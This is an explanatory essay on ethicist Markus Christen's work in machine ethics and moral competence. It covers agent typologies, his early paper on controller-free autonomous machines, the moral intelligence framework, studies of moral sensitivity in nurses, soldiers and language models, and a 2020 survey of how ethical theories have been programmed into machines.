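# Markus Christen on machine ethics and building moral capacities into machines

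## Machine ethics, and Christen's first work on autonomous machines

Markus Christen is an ethicist at the University of Zurich whose work lies between philosophy and the natural sciences. He studied philosophy, physics, mathematics and biology at the University of Bern from 1989 to 1996. After some years in journalism and project management, he earned a doctorate at ETH Zurich in neuroinformatics, the study of how nervous systems process information. According to Stöcklin's university profile, *Difficult to Pigeonhole*, his thesis combined neuroscience with a history of the analogy between brain and computer. In 2011 and 2012 he was a visiting scholar in Darcia Narvaez's moral psychology laboratory at the University of Notre Dame. The University of Zurich's *Markus Christen* page lists him as managing director of its Digital Society Initiative, which studies how digital technology affects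 society. This background helps to explain why he tends to treat morality as measurable, as in the five-part model of moral competence he later developed with Carmen Tanner.

### What machine ethics asks

Machine ethics is the study of how people could design machines, including both software and robots, to act in morally acceptable ways, and whether they should. The practical motive is that machines now do parts of the work of drivers, credit assessors, doctors and soldiers, and anyone who hands over such decisions will want the results to be morally tolerable. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey that Christen co-wrote, reports that some researchers also have a more theoretical motive, because they expect that trying to program an ethical theory will show how well anyone understands it.

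Some writers hold that a machine should not act on its own where people disagree about the right thing to do. The survey replies that holding back is also a choice with moral weight, as the debate over active and passive euthanasia shows, and that a ban forfeits whatever good the machine would have done. Self-driving cars, for instance, might prevent many accidents. This seems right, but it does not follow that the machine should decide. A person could decide instead, so delegating the decision to a machine has to be justified separately for each use.

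### Which machines would count as agents

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who in 2006 distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. He restated the scheme in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and, for a general audience, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. One of Moor's examples is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. A more serious one is the robot camel jockey used in Qatar, which reduces the need to exploit children as riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples are a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right sum, and a cockpit device that warns a pilot when the plane is too close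 to the ground. Unethical behavior can also be built in, as in Moor's example of a computer that a virus has configured to send spam.

An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in many kinds of situation, work out what should be done, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Moor had to take his example from fiction, using the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before acting. A *full ethical agent* also makes such judgements, and has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

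Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents, because full ones might never exist and implicit ones are too modest a goal. In the 2007 version, he conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. If a cash machine differs from an explicit ethical agent only in how many situations its rules cover, then acting "from" ethics, as Moor puts it, may be less special than the phrase suggests. The scheme is still in use. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, examines whether regulators can use it under the European Union's AI Act.

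Tolmeijer and colleagues complain that Moor never defined an agent. It is debatable whether an autopilot is one. For a stricter account they use the philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma's definition of an agent as something that can have intentional mental states capable of producing actions. By that definition, people and dogs are agents, but trees are not, because growing leaves is not an act. A *moral* agent must also be able to choose freely, to deliberate about what it ought to do, and to understand moral rules and apply them correctly in the clear cases.

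In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma explains what these conditions involve. Free choice requires that the agent itself be the direct cause of its behaviour. If someone injects a person with a drug that causes uncontrollable rage, the victim does not freely choose the resulting behaviour. Understanding moral rules requires having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a rule relevant, and applying rules to particular acts, such as seeing that the rule against murder covers setting fire to a person.

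Himma argues that all of these conditions presuppose consciousness, though none of them mentions it. His main reason is that a moral agent must be able to answer for what it does, and praise or punishment makes sense only towards a being that can feel something like pride or shame. On this view, a system without conscious experience cannot be held accountable, however sophisticated its computation.

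Moor had already asked why consciousness should be necessary for doing ethics. A chess program plays well without it because it receives the right information and processes it well. The analogy works for the quality of decisions, but it does little to answer Himma's argument, since nobody holds a chess program to account for a bad move. Moor largely accepts this, and proposes that people treat a faulty robot as the cause of a harm and then repair it.

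The philosopher Jen Semler offers a more direct challenge in *Moral Agency Without Consciousness* (2025). She counts Himma among those who think deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and argues against the requirement. According to MINT Lab's summary of the article, she takes moral agency to consist of four capacities: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler holds that an entity could have all four without any experience. But none of the four is a capacity for shame, so a defender of Himma could still reply that she has described a competent judge of moral questions but not a fitting target of blame.

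Christen and his co-authors did not take a side in this dispute. They note in passing in their survey that current systems do not seem to have the consciousness and intentionality Himma requires, and then replace the word "agent" with *ethical machine*, meaning a machine with some form of ethical theory implemented in it, implicitly or explicitly. They chose the term partly for convenience, but because of that choice the survey is not evidence that Christen thinks machines are, or could become, moral agents.

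### Autonomy without a controller

Christen's earliest paper on autonomous machines, *Towards genuine machine autonomy* (van der Vyver, Christen and colleagues, 2003), predates Moor's categories and contains no ethics. It has six authors, most of them at institutes of neuroinformatics, physics or mathematics. Christen is the second author, and the paper does not distinguish his contribution from the others'. The manuscript is dated December 2003, and a computer science bibliography, *Markus Christen*, lists it as published in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* in 2004.

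The paper begins with an older account from artificial intelligence, in which an autonomous machine makes its own decisions and plans, operates within guidelines, completes tasks independently, learns from mistakes and cooperates with other machines. Van der Vyver and colleagues wanted a more general account because engineers had begun to produce systems by methods such as genetic algorithms, which develop solutions through variation and selection. They therefore call a machine autonomous if its own dynamics drive its development while it interacts with its surroundings.

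This is a weak requirement. It doesn't involve goals, reasons or choices, and a pendulum in a draught would nearly meet it. "Autonomy" here is a term from the physics of dynamical systems, and a machine could be fully autonomous in this sense without meeting any of Himma's conditions. Christen later used a more practical notion. *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017) assesses a robot's autonomy by its energy supply, its independence from human control, its interaction with its surroundings, its ability to learn and its mobility.

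The main example in the early paper is crawling. Snakes crawl in different patterns, or gaits. Some move in a wave, and others wind sideways. The problem is how a machine could settle into one gait if no component selects it. The model is a chaotic system, one so sensitive to its starting point that its typical course never settles into a repeating cycle. Van der Vyver and colleagues use the tent map, a standard textbook case. This rule takes a number between 0 and 1 and produces the next one. In its usual form, the rule doubles *x* if *x* is below one half; otherwise the next number is 2(1 − *x*). The graph of the rule looks like a tent.

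The model treats the environment as a load that puts part of the system's range out of reach. The load cuts off the top of the tent at a height *h*, so any result above *h* becomes *h*. The values in the following example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. If *h* is 0.75, the rule leads from 0.75 to 0.5. Without a load, 0.5 would lead to 1, but the cut reduces that to 0.75, so the system repeats every two steps. A lighter load, with *h* at 0.875, gives a cycle of three steps, from 0.875 to 0.25 to 0.5 and back to 0.875. The rhythm is also robust, because all the values under the flat top lead to the same next number, which removes small disturbances.

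Van der Vyver and colleagues show the same switch, from a period of two to a period of three, when they reduce the load. The load acts as what they call a gait selector, and the system needs no further mechanism for control or adaptation. They add that such machines may need less computation and cost less than conventional designs, and may find solutions that no human anticipated. The example makes the first claim plausible because the design omits a separate control mechanism, but the paper contains no measured comparison, and the model is a one-line equation, not a crawling robot.

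### Why such machines are hard to read

In a rule-based machine, the controller also serves as the interface, because an operator can look up which state the machine is in and which rule comes next. Without a controller, the relation between the machine's inner variables and its outward behaviour is no longer obvious. Plotting the value of every neuron in a neural network would not help, because nobody could read the plot. Theorems show that one can in principle reconstruct a system's dynamics from a single measured quantity over time, but the result would be no clearer to an observer. The observer needs a smaller set of states that correspond to recognisable behaviour.

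Van der Vyver and colleagues expect such states to exist because the world in which a machine operates is highly structured, so the machine's inner variables will tend to move together and its detailed states will form clusters. To show that an algorithm can find such clusters, they applied superparamagnetic clustering to 153 states, each a point in a 166-dimensional space. The method comes from the physics of magnets and treats data points roughly as small magnets that align with their near neighbours. Increasing a parameter that works against alignment splits the data into smaller and smaller groups.

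The result was 8 groups, the largest with 17 per cent of the points and the smallest with 2 per cent, or about three states. This is a fair demonstration that one can compress the data, but it is weak evidence for the larger claim. The paper does not identify the system that produced the 153 states, and it includes no test of whether a machine in one group behaves differently from a machine in another, which an observer would need to know.

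### The display for Ada

Van der Vyver and colleagues also had to decide how to show the states to people. They thought speech would be demanding to implement and not universally understandable. People read posture and faces quickly and rather reliably, which favored a visual display. The researchers rejected the obvious choice, a face, because a human-like display would invite observers to mistakenly project human thoughts and emotions onto the machine. They wanted signs with no prior meaning, so that people would learn what each sign meant by watching what the machine did.

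Their answer was fractals, patterns whose parts resemble the whole. A very short program can generate a great variety of them. One of the paper's examples repeatedly computes a new pair of numbers (*k*, *l*) from the last one. The new *k* is *l* − √|*bk* − *a*| · sign(*k*), and the new *l* is *k* − *a*. Plotting the pairs as points produces a figure whose shape depends on the parameters *a* and *b*. Assigning each state of the machine its own *a* and *b* gives each state its own figure.

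The team built such a display for "Ada – the intelligent space", an exhibit at the Swiss national exhibition Expo.02 in which a neural network connected to sensors and actuators interacted with visitors. Ada's states lay on three axes: satisfaction to frustration, joy to sadness, and surprise to dullness. Each axis had three levels (minus, neutral and plus), giving 27 possible states. The pattern for the current state appeared at the centre of the screen, while earlier patterns moved outwards in growing rings and faded towards the frame, so visitors could see the machine's recent states at a glance.

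This fits poorly with the reasoning behind it. The 27 states were predefined and labelled from the start, so the exhibit did not use the clustering method. The designers kept the human face off the screen, but the labels were words for human feelings, and the designers picked the fractals they thought best expressed each quality. A visitor who saw joy in a pattern may have been picking up the designers' sense of what joy looks like rather than learning from Ada's behaviour.

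The evidence that the display worked is informal. Van der Vyver and colleagues report that even observers with minimal experience noticed at once when the patterns on the screen did not come from Ada's inner states, because the patterns did not seem to fit the behaviour. They do not report the number of observers, the procedure or an error rate. The stated aim was also harder than noticing a mismatch, since it was to predict what a machine will do next. They acknowledge that Ada was only partly autonomous, because visitors had short time slots and experimenting in front of the public was risky, and they planned a further system without those limits.

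### Guilty machines

If a machine's builders cannot predict its behaviour, it is unclear who should be held responsible for the harm it does. Van der Vyver and colleagues do not discuss this question in the autonomy paper. In the same year, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot in principle foresee what those machines will do, and so cannot justly be blamed. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Van der Vyver and colleagues discuss the same technologies as Matthias, including neural networks and genetic algorithms, but they treat unpredictability as a problem of communication. If a display did let operators foresee a machine's behaviour, Matthias's premise would be weaker. This is an inference from the two papers, and neither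 states it.

*Schuldige Maschinen?* ("Guilty machines?"), a German article from 2004, has a subtitle that presents autonomous systems as a challenge to the concept of responsibility. It appeared in volume 9 of the *Jahrbuch für Wissenschaft und Ethik*, a German yearbook of science and ethics, on pages 163 to 191. Only a library catalogue record was available, and it doesn't show whether Christen wrote the article or what it argues. Christen did study the subject later, in experiments on whom people blame when a machine does harm, but those experiments don't show what the 2004 article concluded.

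## What moral competence consists of

After his early work on autonomous machines, Christen turned to human psychology. He and Carmen Tanner developed a framework they called *moral intelligence*, which describes the abilities a person needs to turn moral standards into action. It appeared in 2014 in a book they edited with three colleagues. Corporate scandals and the financial crisis had led many people to ask how to prevent such misconduct. Tanner and Christen thought that changing an organisation's culture would not be enough, because somebody still has to be good at handling moral questions.

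### The five parts

Christen, Faller and colleagues (2014) set out the framework in *Outlining a Serious Moral Games in Bioethics*, a plan for a video game to train medical staff. The *moral compass* is the set of moral standards that guide a person's behaviour, including some the person could not easily put into words. *Moral commitment* is the ability to become and stay motivated to take moral considerations into account. *Moral sensitivity* is the ability to recognise the morally important aspects of a situation. *Moral problem solving* means using those aspects to reach a decision that fits one's own compass, even when they conflict. *Moral resoluteness* is the ability to carry out that decision despite resistance.

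The last three parts form a sequence of noticing, deciding and acting. In 1986 the psychologist James Rest proposed a similar sequence of four components, with motivation third, after noticing the problem and deciding what would be right. Tanner and Christen took motivation out of the sequence. In their model, commitment influences all three stages and gives the standards in the compass their force. Christen and colleagues call commitment a bridge between the compass and the other abilities.

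The change matters because the two models lead to different predictions. On Rest's ordering, someone who cares little about morality could still notice a problem, judge it correctly and then do nothing. If commitment also affects perception, that person will often miss the problem. Christen's studies of moral sensitivity, described below, do not test this directly. Philosophers disagree about whether a judgement that leaves a person unmoved is a moral judgement at all, and Tanner and Christen do not take a position.

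A more serious difficulty is that the model does not assess whether a person's standards are good. If solving a moral problem well means deciding consistently with one's own moral compass, a sincere fanatic could score highly on every ability. Christen and colleagues note that people are moral partly because they can question a moral system, and that the justified rejection of a norm may be a mark of moral agency. But judging whether a rejection is justified requires a standard from outside the model, and it is unclear whether psychology could supply one.

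### What facts can settle

*A Research Program for Empirically Informed Ethics*, which Christen wrote with the philosopher Mark Alfano, introduces the book in which the moral intelligence framework appeared and considers the role of psychology in ethics more generally. Christen and Alfano divide moral agency into the agent's abilities, a normative frame (the norms, values and virtues that guide behaviour) and the context in which the agent acts. Moral intelligence mainly concerns abilities, but the compass brings in the normative frame and commitment connects the two.

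They distinguish three uses of facts in ethics. Facts can frame a problem; for example, nobody can discuss the ethics of stem cell research without knowing what stem cells are. Facts can also show whether an ethical theory relies on a false picture of human psychology. Finally, facts can serve as a foundation, as when philosophers test a theory against people's intuitions about an invented case.

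Christen and Alfano argue that in all three uses the facts involve values. Calling someone "generous" both describes and praises them. Culture and funding influence which parts of morality scientists study. Intuitions about invented cases vary considerably among lay people, and apparently about as much among moral philosophers. Christen and Alfano are therefore sceptical of the sharp line that many philosophers draw between what is and what ought to be.

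This is a good reason to be careful with data, but it doesn't explain how to derive a moral verdict from facts. Christen and Alfano themselves point out that philosophers have used research on moral intuitions both to support normative theories and to deny that intuitions carry any weight. Psychology can show that a training course fails or that a theory demands something people cannot do, but it cannot settle how much a patient's refusal should count against her health.

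### Measuring moral sensitivity

Much of Christen's empirical work in this area concerns moral sensitivity, since a person who never notices a moral question has no reason to think about it. Moral sensitivity is hard to measure because asking people whether a situation raises a moral issue prompts them to look for one.

Ineichen, Christen and Tanner (2017), in *Measuring value sensitivity in medicine*, tried to avoid this by not telling participants that the cases involved moral issues. They also widened the concept to *value sensitivity*, which also covers values that matter in a profession without seeming moral, such as cost-efficiency. Participants read an ambiguous case, which then disappeared from the screen. They selected the statements they associated with the case from a list of eleven, each expressing a value without naming it. The case then reappeared, and they divided ten points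 among the statements they had chosen.

After five cases, participants received a score for each of three groups of values: general moral values such as honesty, the principles of biomedical ethics such as autonomy, and strategic values such as reputation. The score is the share of a group's statements that the person selected, multiplied by the share of all points that the person gave to those statements. Suppose a nurse selects 10 of the 20 statements about biomedical principles and gives them 30 of the 50 points. The nurse's score for that group is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3.

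Ineichen and colleagues compared 37 nurses with 11 people from hospital management and administration. The nurses scored higher on the principles of biomedical ethics (0.39 against 0.32), and the managers scored higher on strategic values (0.11 against 0.05). The groups did not differ significantly on general moral values. The researchers had predicted both differences from the groups' training and daily work, and they warn against concluding that managers are less moral.

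This is weak evidence for the instrument. Most of the nurses were women and most of the managers were men, so the effects of job and gender are hard to separate. The items on the principles also had low internal consistency, with a reliability coefficient of 0.47, where researchers usually want at least 0.7. And the list of statements helps participants notice concerns, because it is easier to recognise a concern on a list than to think of it unprompted.

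### Training it

Katsarov and Christen (2018), in *Promoting the moral sensitivity of police and military personnel*, begin with the reasons people overlook moral questions. Some are overloaded, by stress or by harms too remote to be obvious. Others are biased, for instance towards their own group, or have adopted attitudes that exclude certain people from moral consideration. Katsarov and Christen cite a study by Warner and colleagues in which the intensity of US soldiers' exposure to direct combat best predicted unethical behaviour towards non-combatants.

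Katsarov and Christen's suggestions include imagining how a particular member of another group experiences an event, rehearsing what to do under pressure from a superior, and practising on realistic cases. After Seiler and colleagues ran a one-week course of this kind, officers and soldiers identified more of the considerations relevant to a decision, and the improvement lasted. Katsarov and Christen assume throughout that trainees already want to be moral, so they do not address moral commitment.

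In 2014, Christen and his co-authors also planned a video game in which the player is an assistant physician in a city hospital who earns points for experience and for standing with patients, colleagues and seniors. The hospital's official goals change unpredictably, for example because of cost restrictions, and the player must decide whether to go along with the changes. A hidden layer of the game measures all five parts of moral intelligence. Christen and colleagues acknowledge the obvious problem that players may try out roles precisely because nothing they do has real consequences. In *uMed*, Katsarov, Biller-Andorno and colleagues describe a later game, which Christen co-designed, for training medical students to notice ethical issues and speak up about them.

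In *Educating moral sensitivity in business*, Tanner, Schmocker and colleagues (2022), with Christen as the last of four authors, tested a finished game, *uFin: The Challenge*, with 345 participants. Participants completed a questionnaire on moral sensitivity before and after playing, and the researchers also analysed data from the game. They tested whether the game worked better with prompts to reflect on one's own thinking or nudges towards prosocial behaviour. Playing the game alone appeared to increase moral sensitivity. Neither addition helped, and in some cases the additions reduced what participants learned. The result for reflection is surprising, given how much ethics teaching relies on it. The study measured sensitivity only in a questionnaire and a game, so it does not show whether players notice more moral issues at work.

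### A patient who refuses her medicine

A nursing case can illustrate how the five parts work together. The case and its extension to a robot are not part of Christen's argument, although he and his colleagues mention a similar conflict in psychiatry, where protecting a patient from harm may violate the patient's autonomy.

An elderly woman with dementia pushes away her evening heart tablet and says it is poison. The nurse's compass contains at least two relevant standards: patients should not come to harm, and their wishes count. Commitment keeps the nurse considering both when ten other patients are waiting and it would be easiest to just finish the round. Sensitivity lets the nurse see that the refusal is more than a delay and that crushing the tablet into yoghurt would be a deception.

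For problem solving, the nurse then needs to know whether the woman understands what the tablet is for, whether a missed dose is dangerous tonight, whether she expressed a view when she was lucid, and whether someone else may decide for her. Suppose the nurse decides to wait half an hour, try again with the woman's daughter present, and call the doctor if that fails. The nurse then needs resoluteness to keep to this plan when a senior colleague says to stop fussing and use the yoghurt.

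Suppose a care robot brings the tablet. Its compass would need a standard for refusals by confused patients, and a person would have to choose either that standard or the examples from which the robot learns it. For sensitivity, the robot would need to distinguish a refusal from difficulty in swallowing. A robot that records only "taken" or "not taken" could not detect that there is a moral question. For problem solving, it would need the patient's history and some way to detect when a crucial fact is missing and it should fetch a person.

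Commitment and resoluteness are harder to translate to machines. A robot does not get tired or want to go home, but if its designers reward it for the number of doses it delivers, that goal will compete with the patient's interests at every stage. The practical equivalent of commitment may be a design in which moral considerations affect what the robot looks for as well as the final check on its actions. The dispute over Himma's conditions for moral agency bears on whether the robot would also have to care about the patient. People admire a nurse's resoluteness in resisting a bad instruction, but a robot that overrides staff whenever it is confident would be dangerous. A hospital might want the robot to refuse to hide the tablet but still stop when a nurse tells it to.

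Christen does not seem to have applied moral intelligence to machines himself; searches turned up no text or talk in which he does. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists eleven works under his name, and none of their titles or summaries describes such an application. The nearest is a 2022 article with Matthew Hunt and Nikola Biller-Andorno on drones in humanitarian aid, but it aims to support value sensitivity in the organisations that use drones, not in the drones. *CO-BOLD* (Katsarov, Drews and Trittin-Ulbrich, 2023) likewise describes a game that teaches students to notice the ethical risks of artificial intelligence in business. Others do discuss moral competence in machines. *Robot Morality* (Schmiljun, 2017), for example, examines a different concept of it, developed by Bertram Malle.

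### Moral sensitivity in language models

Researchers who test language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, have also become concerned about whether the models notice what is morally relevant. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate their moral competence. Of these, 66 used fixed sets of cases. Almost all gave the model a scenario in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant features, and only one supplied a raw stream of information.

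A test question might describe a confused patient who refuses a tablet and ask whether the nurse may hide it in the patient's food. Whoever wrote the question has already picked out the refusal and the deception as what matters and left out everything else that happened on the ward that evening, so the model only has to decide. A system reading the ward's full notes would first have to find the moral problem in them.

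Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested what happens when the model has to do more of this work. In their first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 published scenarios by identifying the relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and listing any missing information. Then 590 assessors compared pairs of responses. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that were stripped of morally loaded language and mixed relevant features with irrelevant details. It had 586 assessors and added responses from professional philosophers.

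The table shows how often assessors would prefer a model's identification of the relevant features to the ordinary people's. The percentages are converted from the log-odds that Kilov and colleagues report, and 50 per cent would mean the two were equally good.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
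| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than people at weighting the features in the new scenarios. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions in these scenarios, which suggests the models were weak mainly in the earlier steps.

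The reversal is real but modest, and its cause is uncertain. The new scenarios lacked the usual cues, but they were also unfamiliar, whereas the published ones may have been in the models' training data. Either change could explain the drop. Kilov and colleagues also chose the best of several human responses to each scenario but used each model's first response. This favoured the people, but it did so in both experiments, so it does not readily explain why the results differed. The philosophers did no better than the ordinary people, which could mean that training in ethics doesn't help with such cases or that lay assessors cannot recognise when it does. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

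These researchers do not appear to have taken the idea from Christen. Snoswell and colleagues credit the term "moral sensitivity" to a 2024 paper by Lazar, and Kilov and colleagues cite neither Tanner nor Christen. In psychology, the concept dates back to at least 1982, when Bebeau and Rest developed a test of ethical sensitivity for dentists.

In Tanner and Christen's terms, the five tasks that Kilov and colleagues set cover sensitivity and problem solving, but not commitment or resoluteness. A model could write an excellent answer about the refused tablet and still hide the tablet in the yoghurt if it controlled the robot. Snoswell and colleagues similarly distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and think current models are considerably better at understanding them.

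## How ethics has been programmed into machines

Before language models became common, researchers who wanted a machine to behave ethically usually had to program the ethics themselves. Tolmeijer and colleagues compared these attempts in a 2020 survey. Christen is the fourth of its five authors, and the survey does not separate his views from the others'. The group, which included ethicists and computer scientists, thought that if the two fields worked separately, philosophers might produce theories too abstract to program and computer scientists might program theories they had misunderstood.

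### How the survey worked

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases for the word "implementation" combined with names for the field, such as "machine ethics" and "roboethics". They kept 37 of about 700 results, then followed up related work until they found no more papers that qualified. This gave them 49 papers describing 48 machines.

A paper qualified only if ethical behaviour was its main subject and it described a system in enough detail for someone to build it. The system also had to be explicitly sensitive to ethical considerations, so a machine that was merely safe did not count. The resulting figures describe published designs from before 2020, many of them prototypes, so they are a poor guide to the machines people use now.

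The survey classifies each system on three dimensions. The first is the ethical theory. The second covers non-technical choices, such as how the ethics gets into the machine, whether the designers allow for different moral views, and how they evaluate the result. The third is the technology, from formal logic to neural networks. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the theories but never agreed on four of the papers. The team also sent a draft to 45 authors whose systems it covered. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed changes, mostly minor, and the team revised its classification of four papers.

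### One good deed, several theories

The survey uses a scene on the subway to show how the theories differ. Teenagers are harassing an elderly man, and a woman comes to his aid. A *consequentialist* approves because her action produces the most well-being overall, sparing the man pain and humiliation that outweigh the teenagers' amusement. A *deontologist*, who judges acts by rules and duties, approves because she fulfils a duty to help people in distress. A *virtue ethicist* approves because she shows benevolence and courage. The survey adds *particularism*, the view that general principles are only rules of thumb and each situation needs its own assessment.

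The three main theories all approve of what the woman does, but the choice between them still matters to a programmer, because each theory requires the machine to have different information and is hard to implement for different reasons.

Computers are good at following rules, so duties look easiest to program, but each rule has to include all its exceptions and can become extremely long. Rules can also conflict. For example, a duty to help someone might conflict with a duty not to use force. Ranking the rules helps only if the designer has thought of all the relevant ones beforehand.

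A consequentialist machine has to predict what will happen, decide how far into the future to look, and measure how good each outcome is. Counting survivors may work for a hypothetical accident, but most decisions call for some measure of well-being, and different measures can give different answers. Even with a good measure, simply adding up gains and losses across people may be wrong. The calculation can also take so long that the machine needs shortcuts, and somebody has to check that these still give the right answer.

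Virtue is even harder to program, because watching what an agent does isn't enough to establish that it is virtuous; its reasons matter too. A machine could imitate a virtuous person, but somebody would have to choose which person. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, an article about practical wisdom and self-driving cars, raises the stronger objection that artificial agents, however well they behave, lack the kind of experience needed to act for the right reasons. This may well mean that a car cannot be virtuous, but it does not show that the car will drive badly.

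A particularist machine would have to recognise which features of a new situation matter without relying on general rules, and no one can train it on every case. Some designers combine theories, for example by using rules first and comparing consequences when the rules conflict. They then have to decide when one theory should override the other.

### Rules, examples and mixtures

*Artificial Morality*, a 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach, distinguishes three ways to program ethics into a machine. In a *top-down* approach, designers program principles that people have already worked out. In a *bottom-up* approach, the machine learns from examples. A *hybrid* approach does both. Tolmeijer and colleagues keep this scheme in their survey but separate it from the choice of ethical theory, which some earlier classifications had mixed up with the method. This is useful because a machine can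 also learn duties from data. One system in the survey, for instance, learned society's preferences from people's decisions about moral dilemmas.

Allen and colleagues described the field's goal as designing artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents. The survey avoids the popular term "artificial moral agent", partly because of the doubts about agency and partly because "autonomous", often paired with "agent", meant different things in different systems.

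The roboticist Alan Winfield built a top-down system that the survey includes. As Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains, the robot has a simulator of itself and its surroundings running inside it. Every half second it tries out about 30 possible next actions in the simulator and scores each predicted outcome from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous). A rule resembling Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to harm a human or allow harm through inaction, then influences what the robot does. In the experiments, a second robot played a human heading for a hole. The ethical robot left its own path and intercepted it on every run. When Winfield added a second "human" in danger, the robot often dithered, because it could change its mind every half second, and on one run it saved neither. (Winfield uses the labels the other way round,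 calling rules bottom-up and training top-down.)

Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, describes MedEthEx, a hybrid system that Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson developed to give advice on medical ethics. People supply three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. Each possible action gets a score from −2 to +2 on each duty. In one example, a patient who understands the risks refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, and the likely complications are not too serious. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy and −1 for each of the other duties. Continuing to persuade the patient scores −1 for autonomy and +1 for each of the others. Adding the scores favours persuasion by 1 to 0, but the duties need not carry equal weight, and ethics experts decide which action is right. There were 18 such combinations of scores. The program inferred a rule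 from the experts' verdicts on four of them, and the rule agreed with the experts on the other 14.

In a later version, the program learned a rule for deciding when a robot should report that a patient has not taken a medicine. Let *H*, *B* and *A* be the lead of one action over another in avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The rule prefers the first action if any of these conditions holds:

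- *H* ≥ 1
- *B* ≥ 3
- *H* ≥ −1, *B* ≥ −3 and *A* ≥ −1

Invented scores can illustrate the case of the woman who refuses her heart tablet. If missing the dose would harm her, calling the nurse might score +1 for avoiding harm and leaving her alone −1. *H* is then 2, so the robot calls. If missing the dose would do no harm and only deprive her of a small benefit, calling scores +1 for doing good and −1 for autonomy, and leaving her alone scores the reverse. For calling, *H* is 0, *B* is 2 and *A* is −2, which meets none of the conditions. Leaving her alone meets the last one, so the robot does that. The calculation doesn't test whether she understands what she is refusing, so somebody has to settle that before scoring her autonomy.

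### What the survey found

About half of the systems used a single type of ethical theory, usually one based on duties or consequences. Two were particularist and none used virtue ethics alone. Earlier writers had argued that one classical theory would not be enough, but only about a quarter of the systems combined theories, and Tolmeijer and colleagues found no sign that this was becoming more common. A little under 10 per cent left the choice of theory to whoever installed the system.

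Most designers worked top-down, and logic was the most common technology. Only about 10 per cent relied purely on learning. Almost three quarters of the systems were not designed for any particular field, such as medicine.

More than half of the systems had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example cases whose results looked reasonable. The rest were evaluated by tests or formal proofs, in about equal numbers. Few authors published their code. About one system in five had a user interface, and about three in four needed somebody to prepare the input by hand. These were serious weaknesses for machines meant to act among people, but they were to be expected in research prototypes.

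### What counts as a right answer

Better testing would not have solved the whole problem, because there is no agreed standard for testing whether a machine is ethical. Lay opinion varies between cultures, and widely shared opinions can be wrong, as they once were about slavery. Experts in ethics also disagree. The law does not cover most of everyday life, including most lies. A formal proof can show only that a machine meets its specification, not that the specification is morally right.

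Tolmeijer and colleagues think this matters less in practice than in philosophy, because people mostly agree about ordinary situations and designers can keep machines away from the hard ones. But hard situations are difficult to avoid, at least in patient care, where even the routine task of handing out tablets produced a conflict between a patient's safety and her wishes.

The survey concludes that no single classical theory captures human morality. Its authors recommend combining ethical theory with the standards of a particular field, then discussing the result with the people who will use the machine. Drawing on public opinion raises the problems of whose values count and how to measure and combine them. The authors favour narrow applications, partly because artificial general intelligence did not exist at the time, but they admit that a method developed for one field may not transfer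 to another.

They also suggest that a machine could support a human decision instead of making it, by summarising the data, interpreting them, listing the options or recommending one. This is in slight tension with their reply to those who would bar machines from acting where people disagree, because a machine that only advises is already barred from acting on its own. In that reply, besides their points about inaction and lost benefits, they say that a ban would do nothing to encourage discussion of the disagreement, and that such discussion might lead to new ethical insights. This last argument is weak, since people have long debated euthanasia without robots being involved.

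### Whether to build them at all

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), the technology ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins rejected all the usual reasons for building machines that reason morally. They argue that a machine can work where lives are at stake without making moral decisions. For example, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and informs the operator, who decides what to do. They also argue that people can limit the harm machines do without giving them moral reasoning. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. In their view, people would already need to know the right answers to claim that machines would be better at ethics, and those who hand over their moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. They therefore want engineers to build "safe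 robots" and call them that. They propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academic research continues.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety is enough for a toaster but not for every machine. Safety keeps a robot from pushing anyone into a river, but it does not make the robot rescue anyone. Sometimes a machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, or against a different value, as when a patient refuses medicine. Formosa and Ryan reject any blanket rule for or against giving machines moral reasoning, but they think machines may need it in such cases if passing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

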